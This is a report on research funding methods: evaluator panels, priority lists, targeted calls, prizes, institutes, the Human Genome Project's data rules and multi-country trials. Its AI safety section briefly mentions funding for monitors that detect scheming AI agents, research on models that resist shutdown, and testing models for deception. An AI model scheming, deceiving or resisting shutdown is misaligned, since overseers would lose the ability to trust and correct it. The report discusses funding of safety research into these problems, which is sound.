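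When there are several evaluators, the fund's donors also say how much they trust each one, and the program combines the evaluators' curves. The evaluators see the simulated result, discuss it and redraw their curves, and the donors make the final decision. The fund designed the process to favour projects that excite at least one evaluator over projects that everybody finds acceptable. In a simplified version, six evaluators each control $1 million. If one loves a project and the other five would give it nothing, the project can still get up to $1 million, even though its average score would be close to the bottom.

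The S-process treats disagreement very differently from the 2025 survey, which averaged respondents' scores. O'Brien's respondents disagreed most about designing AI systems whose safety people can verify mathematically. The twelve people who rated this area gave scores so far apart that some must have thought it vital and others close to useless, and its average put it 45th. Under the S-process, a few enthusiasts on the panel could have secured it a substantial grant. That is an advantage for a funder that expects most of its benefit to come from a few big successes.

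It also makes a single evaluator's mistakes more consequential. Someone who overrates a project can fund it without persuading anyone else, and an evaluator who thinks the project is harmful has to persuade that colleague in discussion, because declining to fund it does not cancel the colleague's money. The curves are also guesses, since an evaluator may have a fair idea of what a laboratory would do with its first $100,000 but very little idea of what it would do with its tenth $100,000, and the size of the grant depends on both.

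## Getting researchers to work on the chosen problems

Once a funder has chosen its problems, it needs scientists to work on them. The cheapest approach is to publish the list and hope that researchers and other funders act on it. Many organisers of priority-setting exercises do little more. *Uptake and Impact of priority setting exercises in nutrition research publications*, by Hawwash, Pinxten and colleagues, covers 28 exercises, 15 of which described no follow-up activities.

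### Whether published priorities lead to research

More than a hundred partnerships of patients, carers and clinicians have used the James Lind Alliance's method to agree top-ten lists of research questions. Tatum's dissertation, *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, examined 525 of their questions. About 17% had led to funded research, and 45% had received some kind of follow-up, including the funded research and smaller steps such as a brief for a doctoral project.

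Questions were more likely to lead to funded research if they were near the top of a list or specified all four elements of a clinical trial: the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. "Does exercise help?" specifies only the treatment, and a funder can't estimate the cost of a study until someone supplies the other three.

Somebody has to do that work after the list is finished. *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships* (Staley, Crowe and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 20 people who between them knew 25 partnerships. Several organisers said they had underestimated how much effort this stage would take. Inviting funders to meetings was not enough to influence their decisions, because each funder also had to consider its own remit, review panels and scientific priorities. Developing a call for proposals with a funder after the list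 was done worked better. Diabetes UK approached possible partners at the start so that they could launch joint calls at the end.

The partnership on chronic Lyme disease had the worst result. Doctors disagree about its origin and treatment, and the patients' organisation could not recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group. Seven years later, nobody in Britain had done research on any of the partnership's priorities.

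Even when a listed question is funded, the list may not be the reason. *More than a Top 10* (Staley and Crowe, 2019), an earlier report on the same interviews, warns that funders and researchers may use the lists to justify what they already planned to do.

The record in nutrition is weaker. Hawwash and her team looked at 21 of the exercises and read 338 papers that cited them. Only 28 papers, or 8%, took up a question from a list, while almost two-thirds cited the exercise as background. The median exercise had one paper that acted on it. Four exercises accounted for 20 of the 28 papers, and nine had none, including one on zinc that used the CHNRI scoring method.

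The organisers were more positive. Of the 18 who gave Hawwash and colleagues usable survey answers, 17 rated the impact of their exercise as intermediate or higher, and only two said that no funder had used the results. Organisers have a reason to overrate their own work, but a funder can act on a list without any later paper citing it, so the citation count probably misses some of the effect.

None of these studies compares listed questions with similar questions that missed the list, so we can't tell from them how much research the lists caused. The James Lind lists achieved very little if funders would have paid for 15% of the questions anyway, but a lot if they would have paid for only 2%. The higher success rate of top-ranked questions doesn't show that the lists made the difference, because patients and funders may have liked the same questions.

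A better test would use the shortlists from the partnerships' final workshops, which are published along with the top ten. It would check whether funders support questions ranked ninth or tenth more often than those ranked eleventh or twelfth. Questions ranked so closely should be about equally good, so a large gap in funding would suggest that a place in the top ten affects funding.

### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

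The NIH encourages scientists to work on some problems by issuing calls that set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists study, and concluded that even a small change of subject requires a lot of money.

In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) first asked whether winning one of these grants changes a scientist's research. Like the economists who measured spillovers between diseases, he compared equally good proposals that had different chances of funding because the NIH's institutes have separate budgets. Simply comparing winners with losers would have been misleading, because the winners probably had better proposals. He reports that winners published more than comparable losers and that their papers were closer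 to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

To estimate the cost of changing subject, Myers looked at who chose to apply. In simplified form, his model is:

- expected payoff from applying = value of the expected funding − cost of applying and changing subject

The expected funding depends on the total available and on the number of competitors. The cost depends on how far the call is from the scientist's earlier work. Myers measured that distance with an algorithm that compares the topics in two texts:

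- similarity = sum over all topics of (weight of the topic in text A × its weight in text B)

A topic gets more weight if the text mentions it often and other texts rarely do. Two papers about the Zika virus therefore count as more similar than two papers about infection in general.

The similarity of a call to a scientist's past work affected whether they applied much more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times as large an effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

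Myers estimates that a scientist would need about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work, which is a modest change. For example, a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys could easily move on to testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys. To make a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV equally attractive, a funder would have to quadruple the money the virologist could expect. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the difference at $1 million a year. For a 30% change in subject, Myers estimates that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million, which is more than any of the NIH's common grants provides.

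Scientists often make changes of that size, so many of them must have reasons other than money. The estimate also comes from biomedicine, where one piece of laboratory equipment can cost over $100,000. NIH staff told Myers that they use these calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, and some of the gaps exist because scientists find the subjects unattractive. Persuading scientists to take up a fashionable subject may be cheaper. But even when equipment and fashion aren't obstacles, scientists still have to learn the new subject. Gautheron (2023) followed 2,195 high-energy physicists between 2000 and 2019 and found that the effort this takes influenced which subjects they moved to as their field changed.

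A funder with $10 million could therefore persuade only two or three established biomedical scientists to change their subject by 30%. It would do better to look for people already working close to the problem, or for students and postdocs who have not yet specialised. A one-off call for proposals is also unlikely to build a lasting field if the winners return to their old subjects within five years.

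Scientists respond to how much funding they can expect, so a small funder can also attract them by limiting the number of applicants. If ten equally strong applicants compete for $2.5 million, each can expect $250,000 on average. The funder could raise that to about $1 million by increasing its budget to $10 million or by inviting only two or three applicants. Inviting fewer applicants is much cheaper, but the funder has to know whom to invite.

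Myers found that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists than open competitions did, and that this may more than offset their extra cost.

### Calls, long grants, prizes and institutes

Besides issuing calls for proposals, funders get people to work on a problem by backing individuals for many years, paying for results after they are achieved, or setting up new organisations.

| Instrument | What the funder gets | When it pays | How it can fail |
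|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted call | Several projects on a stated subject | Before the work | Applicants relabel existing work, or leave the subject when the grant ends |
| Long grant to a person | A proven researcher who is free to explore | Before the work, for years | The researcher loses interest in the funder's problem |
| Prize | A result that passes a published test | After success | Few people can afford to enter, or the winning entry passes the test without solving the problem |
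| Advance purchase commitment | A supply of a finished product | On delivery | The funder sets the wrong price or pays for a product that was coming anyway |
| New institute | A full-time team with shared equipment and plans | Before and during the work | It takes staff from similar organisations and is hard to close |

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American non-profit, is the best-known funder that supports researchers rather than specific projects. It judges applicants by their research as a whole and supports them for seven years or more, according to *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding*. It also encourages them to take risks and enter fields that are new to them.

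Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso tested this approach in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). They tracked the work of 73 life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) had appointed in 1993, 1994 and 1995, following them through 2006 (described in Guild of Scientific Troubadours, *Make better science less limits longer time*, 2009). They compared the HHMI scientists with others who had won prestigious early-career awards but relied mainly on NIH grants. They gave more weight to those whose records most resembled the HHMI scientists' records before appointment.

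The main estimate is that Howard Hughes support led scientists to publish 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. These scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before their appointment. That fits the idea that they took more risks, since scientists who were simply better at research should have had fewer failures as well as more successes.

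The three economists attributed the difference to the terms of the funding. *'Science by consensus' impedes scientific creativity and progress* quotes their description of NIH funding as having "short grant cycles, predefined deliverables, and unforgiving renewal policies". But Howard Hughes did not choose its scientists at random. Its judges may have recognised people who were about to do outstanding work, and matching scientists on past papers would not capture that. Its scientists also received a secure income, detailed feedback and the prestige of the Howard Hughes name, any of which could have raised their citations, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from the length of the grants.

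A later survey suggests that making grants longer does little on its own. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered academics hypothetical grants of randomly varied size and length, and asked how each would affect their research. Only tenured academics said longer grants would make them more willing to take risks, and the effect was small. Respondents strongly preferred more money to more time. Myers and Tham conclude that the design of a grant affects who applies more than it affects what the winners do. People may not predict their own behaviour well, but these answers make it harder to credit Howard Hughes's success to patience alone.

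If selection matters this much, funders could gain a lot by choosing better people. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham estimate that dividing existing resources better among researchers would raise scientific output as much as a budget increase of about 40% under the current division. However, they found that it is often hard to predict which researchers have too few resources.

For a funder with a specific problem in mind, another drawback of long grants to people is that the recipients can change topics. A virologist with seven years of secure funding can stop working in the second year on the virus the funder cares about. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute can accept that because it aims to support good biology of any kind.

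A prize avoids the problem by paying only for the result. The funder has to describe the result well enough for a judge to recognise it, which is easier for an engineering target than for a new theory. Entrants have to pay for their own work until they win, which favours people with savings or a rich employer.

In an *advance purchase commitment*, a funder promises to buy a product that meets an agreed standard. The largest example is the commitment for the pneumococcal vaccine. Pneumococcus causes pneumonia and meningitis, and in the 2000s it killed hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in countries too poor to interest vaccine companies. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to subsidise the vaccine. Manufacturers that signed up agreed to supply it for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. The subsidy paid them another $3.50 for each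 early dose, enough for about 430 million doses.

GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer signed in 2010, and the first countries began vaccinating within a year. The economist Michael Kremer, who had helped design the scheme, estimated with two colleagues in 2020 that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives. A vaccine from a third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, was approved for the programme at about $2 a dose.

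It's harder to say what the commitment itself achieved. Both companies were already far along in developing vaccines for rich countries when the donors made their promise, so the money mainly led them to build more factory capacity and sell cheaply. Kremer and his colleagues found that coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than it did for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment, though this is a single comparison between two different vaccines. Médecins Sans Frontières argued that the donors had overpaid two very profitable companies. The case is good evidence that a purchase commitment can speed up delivery, but poor evidence that it can start research on a distant problem.

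An institute suits problems that a funder can't describe in advance, because its staff can change direction without applying for a new grant. There is little evidence on whether institutes produce better research than outside grants. The NIH spent about $5 billion on its own laboratories and $39 billion on outside research in 2022, yet *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* notes that the relative merits of the two have received little attention.

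*Big Science vs. Little Science* found that two small grants yielded 20% more high-impact articles than one grant of the same total value, which is a reason not to put too much money in one place. But the study compared individual researchers, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from putting 50 people in one building with enough computing power.

### Bringing new researchers into AI safety

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, launched a targeted call for technical AI safety research in February 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* gives the budget as $40 million. Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, and could ask for anything from credits for commercial models to funding to start an organisation.

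Several features of the call make sense in light of Myers's work. It covered 21 research areas, so many AI researchers could find one close to their existing work, and a 300-word form made it easy to apply. Such a broad call also gives the funder less control, because a researcher who already works on interpretability can win a grant and carry on much as before. The grant is useful if lack of money was holding the work back, but it doesn't bring a new person to the problem.

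Smaller funding calls have the same difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of a little over $5 million, an average of roughly $460,000 each. One recipient, Apollo Research, was funded to work on monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, which is close to what it was already known for. By Myers's figures for biomedicine, grants of this size would be far too small to get an established scientist to change direction.

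Moving into AI safety may be easier than moving between branches of biology. An engineer who trains language models can often test them for deception with the same software and chips, without having to rebuild a laboratory. A university researcher may not be able to afford the chips, however. A grant of computing time removes that obstacle, but it does little for a team that lacks people to design the experiments.

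Fellowships recruit people before they have specialised. The best-known is MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers and takes more than 100 people a year. Longterm Wiki reports that 78% of MATS alumni work in alignment, and that Anthropic pays fellows in its own programme $2,100 a week and hires over 40% of them full time. Six months at that rate costs about $55,000. Myers considers $4 million necessary to redirect one established biologist by 30%, and the same amount would pay the stipends of about 73 fellows. Mentors and computing would add a lot to the cost, and a fellow is no substitute for a senior scientist who can run a laboratory.

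The 78% also overstates what MATS achieves, because people who apply to an alignment fellowship already want to work on alignment. To measure the programme's effect, the organisers would have to follow the applicants they narrowly rejected. Choosing by lottery among candidates near the cut-off would give them a fair comparison. The same applies to ARENA, a course that teaches the engineering skills for alignment work. ARENA received about $1 million from Open Philanthropy in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*.

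Prizes have had a small role. Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 towards a contest for ideas on the shutdown problem, the problem of building an AI system that doesn't resist being turned off (Longterm Wiki, *AI Alignment Awards*). Judges can assess such ideas only by argument, because nobody can test them on the systems that matter most. A prize would work better for making open-weight models resistant to hostile retraining, because the funder could publish a test of how much retraining a model withstands. A purchase commitment could suit secure testing systems if AI companies or governments agreed in advance to use them.

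### The $160 million grant to Resolution

Resolution, a non-profit institute that started in June 2026 under the name Sequent, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving the following month. Coefficient confirms the amount and calls the grant its largest for AI safety so far. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base is $108 million, part of which Resolution will pass on to other researchers. The remaining $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

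Geoffrey Irving leads the organisation, which wants principled reasons to believe an AI system is aligned, rather than just tests that the system passes. Its staff will combine mathematical theory with experiments and use AI systems to do part of the reasoning. Nobody can yet say what a solution would look like, so a funding call with a fixed target would suit this work poorly. It needs researchers who can drop a line of theory when it fails and start another the next day.

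The conditions on the $52 million protect Coefficient if Resolution can't find enough people or doesn't need the computers, but they don't depend on whether the research succeeds. Resolution could hire 100 excellent theorists, use every chip it asked for, make no progress on alignment and still qualify for the full amount.

The decision was also quick. Resolution says it took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation of the grant. Coefficient approved another $10 million within 12 days of a first conversation, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Speed helps recruit people who have other offers, and Coefficient thinks dangerous systems could arrive within a few years. However, the evidence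 that expert reviewers often disagree suggests that a different pair of people might have decided differently, and an error on a grant this large would cost as much as errors on hundreds of ordinary ones.

How much new research the grant buys depends on where the staff come from. According to its launch announcement, Resolution is being joined by researchers from Timaeus, another alignment organisation, and from the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (Resolution). They may well get more done with more computing power and colleagues nearby, but they were already working on alignment, and the institute now has to replace the ones it lost.

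### Competing with AI companies for staff

Many of the people safety organisations want to hire could work for an AI company, which can offer shares as well as a salary. Resolution says it pays well above what academia and non-profits usually offer but won't match the equity at the leading companies. For the same reason, Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries.

Higher pay is an expensive way to add researchers, because an organisation that offers newcomers more usually has to raise everyone else's pay too. Suppose a field employs 100 people at $200,000 each, and raising the salary to $300,000 would attract ten more from AI companies. The total annual cost would go from $20 million to $33 million, or $1.3 million for each extra researcher. The rise might still be worth paying for if it stops existing staff from leaving. If 20 of the original 100 would have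 left for AI companies without it, the field would have had 80 people at a cost of $16 million. The rise would then add 30 people for $17 million, or about $567,000 each.

Safety doesn't always benefit when a researcher leaves an AI company. Some company employees already work on safety, with access to unreleased models that outsiders rarely see. The reason to move them would be that elsewhere they could study or publish things their employer would discourage. The case is simpler for engineers who make models more capable, but they would also have to switch to safety research.

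Coefficient is trying to recruit employees of leading AI companies through Project Tailwind, which looks for people to found ambitious safety organisations. It believes many of these employees could do more good by starting their own projects. Anthropic's stock-market listing may help, since employees who have sold their shares can afford a lower salary. The restrictions on selling end during 2027, so any effect should become visible that year. If few people leave even then, pay was probably not the main thing keeping them, and funders would have to offer more of the other things the companies provide, such as large computing budgets and access to the newest models.

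## Coordinating investigators across countries

When several groups work on the same problem, the funder has to decide how closely they should coordinate. Groups that never talk may repeat one another's experiments or report results that can't be compared, but requiring them to agree on everything can lead to years of meetings. Coordination is even harder when the groups are in different countries, because they usually have different funders and no single funder can direct them all.

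| Arrangement | What participants share | Who can enforce it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided labour (Human Genome Project) | A quality standard and rules on releasing data | The biggest funders, through grant conditions and the threat of exclusion | National policies conflict with the common rules |
| Central laboratories (AIDS vaccine collaboration) | Tests, samples and data | One funder that pays everybody | The common test measures the wrong thing |
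| Joint calls (European research agencies) | A subject, a review panel and a ranking | Each agency, but only over its own researchers | One country's money runs out and a weaker project replaces a better one |
| One trial protocol (RECOVERY and Solidarity) | Treatments, outcome measures and patient data | A national health service, or each country that joins | Approvals take too long, or everyone tests the wrong treatments |

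### How the Human Genome Project divided the work

Between 1990 and 2003, the Human Genome Project worked out the order of the roughly three billion bases, or chemical letters, in human DNA. Twenty centres in six countries did the sequencing. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, who had run the project for the NIH, Wellcome and the US Department of Energy, point out in *The Human Genome Project* (2003) that nobody controlled the whole budget. But the NIH and Wellcome together paid for 90% of the human sequencing, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), so they had most of the power.

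The job was easy to split. A centre could sequence its own stretch of a chromosome without waiting for the others, and anyone could count the bases it had finished. The main risks were that two centres would sequence the same stretch, or that one would reserve a large region and then make slow progress. At meetings in Bermuda in 1996 and 1997, the centres agreed to list the regions they planned to sequence on a public index. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data* gives the limits they set in 1997:

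- A claim lasted no more than a year.
- Each region had to be at least one million bases long.
- A centre could claim about three times as much as it had released in the previous year.

A centre that released 5 million bases in one year could therefore claim about 15 million the next. Centres that had released very little couldn't reserve much, even if they promised to do more.

The centres also agreed that most of the sequence should have no more than one error in 10,000 bases, a rate that would allow about 300,000 errors in the whole genome. Each centre had to close the gaps in its own regions. Two other centres checked randomly chosen files from each centre, and NIH staff followed every centre's output through weekly reports. The managers had a plan for moving unfinished work to another centre, but Collins and colleagues say they never had to use it. The NIH had already phased out centres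 that fell short on output and cost.

### Releasing data within a day

The project is best known for its rules on sharing data. In the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*, David Haussler recalls that before the project began, a successful biologist "held onto their own data as long as they could". In the early 1990s the project's American funders gave researchers six months to release their data.

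John Sulston, who ran the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St Louis had shared data daily while sequencing the DNA of a nematode worm. In 1996 they persuaded participants at a meeting in Bermuda to do the same for human DNA. Sequencing centres would automatically put assembled stretches of more than 1,000 bases online, preferably every day, and send finished sequence straight to public databases. The next year's meeting raised the minimum to 2,000 bases.

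The main reasons were practical. Centres could see what the others had done, avoid repeating it and find mistakes early. Publication also made it harder for anyone to patent a gene whose function nobody knew. Maynard Olson, who had mapped the yeast genome, objected that a laboratory needs more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine is working. Sulston replied that centres would label the early data as unfinished, and scientists could ignore it if they preferred. Official reports called the vote unanimous, but some of the people Maxson Jones and colleagues interviewed remember dissent.

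The funders could enforce the rules at most centres through grant conditions. Wellcome did so in 1996, and in April 1997 the NIH's genome institute told its large sequencing centres to release data within 24 hours (NHGRI 2012). American law lets universities patent inventions made with public money, so the NIH could discourage patents but could not forbid them outright.

Germany was harder to persuade. Its research ministry let scientists keep data confidential for up to six months, then gave three months' privileged access to a group of drug companies that had paid for none of the sequencing. In March 1997 Collins and Patrinos warned the ministry that a country with such a policy was not taking part in the Human Genome Project. The ministry suspended the companies' privileged access that month, and by early 1998 it had exempted its sequencing centres from the policy. It later told Maxson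 Jones and colleagues that it could not trace any patents to the arrangement.

Japan received a more polite warning in 1998. Its leading centre already followed the Bermuda rules, and two other teams finished their grants under the old rules. Neither Japan nor France ever adopted the Bermuda rules as formal policy. Officials mostly let their sequencing centres ignore national policy, which avoided conflict but left outsiders with no formal commitment to enforce.

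Centres often fell short of the one-day rule too. In 1997 some released data only every three months because of technical problems. The rule also applied to assembled stretches of sequence, so it depended on the sequencing method. In whole-genome shotgun, a newer method, scientists break up the entire genome at random and assemble the pieces late in the project, so the rule would have left most of the data private for years. The NIH had to extend its policy to cover this method.

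Open data seems to have helped other scientists. In 2013 the economist Heidi Williams compared genes released by the public project with genes that a private rival, Celera, had kept in a paid database. According to Maxson Jones and colleagues, the public genes had 20–30% more scientific citations and a similar advantage in the development of diagnostic tests. But this comparison was between free and restricted data, so we can't infer from it whether releasing data after one day was better than releasing it after a month.

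### Central laboratories for AIDS vaccines

Nobody knows which HIV vaccine design will work, so researchers can't divide the search into regions. Several teams have to try different ideas, and someone has to compare them. If each team measures immune responses in its own way, a better result may only mean that the team used an easier test.

In July 2006 the Gates Foundation announced the Collaboration for AIDS Vaccine Discovery, a network to solve this problem, with 16 grants worth $287 million over five years. Eleven groups of researchers would design vaccines, and five central facilities would test them and handle the data. According to the foundation's *Foundation Funds Major New Collaboration to Accelerate HIV Vaccine Development* (2006), the aim was to compare results openly and prioritize the most promising approaches quickly.

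The foundation refused applications from individual laboratories. According to a news article reposted by NATAP, an AIDS information service, applicants had to form consortia, set milestones, agree to share data and ensure that any patents would not keep a vaccine out of reach of poor countries. The first grants brought together 165 investigators from 19 countries.

Five central facilities received $92 million, almost a third of the Gates Foundation's $287 million for AIDS research. Three of them, laboratory networks led by Duke University, the NIH and the University of Washington, would measure immune responses so that the different approaches could be compared directly for the first time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gates Foundation Donates $287 Million for AIDS Research*. The fourth, in Germany, would store specimens, and the fifth, in Seattle, would manage data and statistics.

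Suppose two teams each send blood from people who received its vaccine to the same laboratory, which tests all the samples against the same 12 strains of HIV. If antibodies from the first vaccine block six strains and antibodies from the second block two, the difference can't be due to the teams using different tests.

The foundation could enforce this because it paid everyone in the network. Researchers had to agree to use the standardised laboratories as a condition of their grants, according to VAX's *New funding for AIDS vaccine research*. But teams with another source of money could carry on using their own tests. The foundation's grants came to about $57 million a year, compared with the $682 million spent worldwide on AIDS vaccine research in 2004.

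There is little evidence about what the network achieved. In two and a half years it grew to 400 investigators in 21 countries and more than $327 million in funding, according to VAX's *CAVD Reports Progress Toward AIDS Vaccine Development*. These figures come from the network's own review, and VAX belongs to the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative, which received $23.7 million of the original grants. An independent evaluation would have to test whether the network abandoned weak vaccines sooner than similar teams that had no central laboratories.

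No HIV vaccine had reached the market by the mid-2020s. The central laboratories could only compare the vaccines that researchers gave them, so the lack of a vaccine doesn't show that they failed. They may have saved money by identifying weak candidates before anyone ran an expensive trial, a benefit that a count of successful vaccines would leave out.

Central testing also carries a risk that testing in separate laboratories avoids. If the shared test measures an immune response that doesn't protect people, all 11 groups will refine their vaccines to produce the wrong response.

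### Joint calls and common pots

In a joint call, research agencies from several countries invite proposals on one subject and share a review panel. The European Commission often adds money. TU Dresden's *ERA-Nets and JPIs*, a guide for applicants, says these programmes usually aim for teams of three to seven partners and approve more than 20% of proposals.

The agencies may agree on a ranking and still disagree about who should pay for it. They have three options:

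- In a **real common pot**, every country puts in money, and the call funds the best projects wherever the researchers work.
- In a **virtual common pot**, each country pays only for its own researchers.
- In a **mixed common pot**, each country pays for its own researchers, and a smaller shared fund fills gaps.

Suppose that countries A, B and C have €2 million each. Every project has partners in two countries, and each partner needs €1 million. The panel ranks four projects:

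| Rank | Partners | Real pot | Virtual pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | Funded | Funded |
| 2 | A and C | Funded | Funded |
| 3 | A and B | Funded | Rejected, because A has spent its €2 million |
| 4 | B and C | Rejected, because the pot is empty | Funded |

Both pots spend €6 million on three projects. With the real pot, the call funds the top three, but researchers in A receive €3 million and those in C receive only €1 million. C's government has then spent €1 million on other countries' scientists, which it may find hard to defend at home. With the virtual pot, every country gets back what it put in, but the call funds the fourth-best project instead of the third.

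That loss may be small. Reviewers agree so little about good proposals that the difference between third and fourth place could easily be luck. The loss would be greater if the funders had to skip from third place to fifteenth, or if no suitable project lower down joined B and C. In that last case, each of those countries would keep €1 million it had meant to spend.

A mixed pot can prevent this. If the European Commission adds €1 million to fill gaps, that money can cover A's share of project 3. B pays the other share, and C has €1 million left over. If the Commission adds €2 million, the agencies can fund all four projects.

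ERA-LEARN (2015), a support service for European research partnerships, surveyed networks that receive such a top-up, which could cover up to 33% of a call's spending. Two-thirds of the networks that replied held back part of the top-up, usually 30–50%, to balance the budgets and divided the rest among the agencies. The other third planned to pool the top-up and fund as many good proposals as possible, even if some agencies got none of it. The survey is more than ten years old, but most agencies evidently wanted a guaranteed share.

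Whether or not funding agencies pool their money, each generally applies its own rules to its own researchers. In a 2024 call on urban research, for example, each agency attached an annex of its rules to the common text. The record of changes in Staatscourant (2024), the Dutch official gazette, shows agencies adding and updating annexes through August and into September. If an agency decides that one partner has broken its national rules, the whole international project can fail, and the other agencies can't overrule that decision.

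Virtual pots also give researchers a reason to choose partners by country instead of by skill. In the example, many scientists in A want money, so a scientist in B has a better chance of being funded with a partner in C, even if the best person for the work is in A.

### One trial protocol in many hospitals

When the COVID-19 pandemic began in 2020, doctors started hundreds of small trials, many testing the same drugs. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* covers 251 trials that had reported results. Half had about 100 participants or fewer, and 89% took place in a single country.

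A simple calculation shows why 100 participants are too few. Suppose that 25% of hospital patients die with ordinary care and that a drug would cut this to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5% threshold for a false alarm, a trial needs:

- patients in each group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates, 0.25 and 0.20, and 7.84 comes from the chosen 80% power and 5% significance level. The trial needs about 1,090 patients in each group, or 2,180 in all. A trial of 100 patients would have less than a 10% chance of detecting the benefit, even though the drug would save one patient in 20.

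RECOVERY, a British Covid-19 trial run from the University of Oxford, was large enough to show that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020 and used one short protocol in 176 National Health Service organisations. Its leaders announced the dexamethasone result that June. Of about 2,100 patients who received the drug, 22.9% died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of about 4,300 who received usual care. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% died with the drug and 41.4% without it.

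The World Health Organization's Solidarity trial used a common protocol in 405 hospitals in 30 countries. It enrolled 11,330 patients and tested four drugs, including hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria treatment. In results reported in October 2020, none of the four clearly reduced deaths in hospital. This was still useful, because doctors could stop using drugs that didn't help. By May 2021 researchers had registered more than 400 separate studies that included hydroxychloroquine.

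In 2021, Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration estimated how many of the trial arms (groups of patients who receive a particular treatment) in the worldwide effort could have produced a usable answer. Only about 5% were in trials that assigned patients at random and had enough of them. Other trials could still be useful, since early studies of dosage or safety can be small, but few doctors could have based a treatment decision on their results.

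Sacks and North (2021) examined randomised trials in the United States and found that many were too small to detect an important fall in deaths. A single trial with all the patients from the trials of one class of treatment would have had a more than 98% chance of detecting it. The country therefore had enough patients in trials, but they were split among too many small ones. Statisticians can combine small trials afterwards, but only if doctors measured the same outcomes in similar patients, and the answer comes later than it would from one large trial.

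One health service ran almost all the hospitals in the RECOVERY trial, an advantage few international trials have. Britain's chief medical officers asked doctors to enrol patients and discouraged them from giving unproven drugs outside trials. The World Health Organization could only invite countries to join the Solidarity trial. Each country had its own regulators and ethics committees, and many had to find their own staff.

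DisCoVeRy, a European branch of Solidarity, shows how coordinating a trial across countries can go wrong. Its organisers hoped to enrol more than 3,000 patients in several countries. *An Update on SARS-CoV-2 Clinical Trial Results* lists results for 603 patients at 30 sites, all in France and Luxembourg. Countries that want to share a trial in the next epidemic would do better to agree on contracts and approvals before the epidemic starts.

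A shared protocol also means that a bad choice of drug uses up patients at every site who could have helped test a better one. RECOVERY and Solidarity reduced this risk by testing several treatments at once and dropping those that failed. RECOVERY also added new treatments during the trial.

### What it costs to work together

Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler studied research grants shared by several universities, beginning with 62 projects that the US National Science Foundation had supported in 1998 and 1999. According to the abstract in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, projects that involved more universities had significantly worse coordination and reported fewer good results, while those that involved more disciplines reported as many good results as those with fewer. Distance and separate institutions seemed to cause more trouble than differences in training.

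Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, then examined 491 projects, asking about coordination and about results such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Again, projects with more universities reported fewer results. They also did less to coordinate their work, which statistically accounted for the difference in results. Dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between investigators were the activities that best predicted success.

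This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a funder can make working together easier. The investigators described their own projects, and the projects were not randomly assigned to one or more universities, so those spread across many universities may have attempted harder problems.

*Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams* (Cummings, 2010) lists problems that earlier researchers had linked to distance: fewer informal conversations, less awareness of what colleagues are doing, and more delays and misunderstandings. The number of relationships also grows faster than the number of centres, from 10 pairs among five centres to 190 among 20.

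Working across universities has benefits too. In *Multi-University Research Teams*, Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi (2008) analysed 4.2 million papers and found that teams from several universities produced the highest-impact papers when they included a top university. This doesn't contradict Cummings and Kiesler, because a collaboration that falls apart may never publish a paper, and would then appear in a survey of grants but not in a database of papers. Elite universities may also attract partners who would have done well anyway.

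Mors and colleagues suggest that dispersed teams may perform better overall but take longer to shift effort between lines of research. A funder that expects to change direction often should probably prefer fewer sites.

Several measures seem to help. In the study of 62 projects, bringing distant researchers together in person slightly reduced the disadvantage of involving many universities. The Human Genome Project's centres met regularly, and from 1998 the five largest also held a weekly telephone call. In part of each call, one centre presented a new technique to the others, as in a laboratory meeting. Collins and colleagues admit that the early calls were prickly, because the centres had been competing for the same money a few months earlier. Eight scientists also took personal responsibility for bringing the finished chromosomes up to standard.

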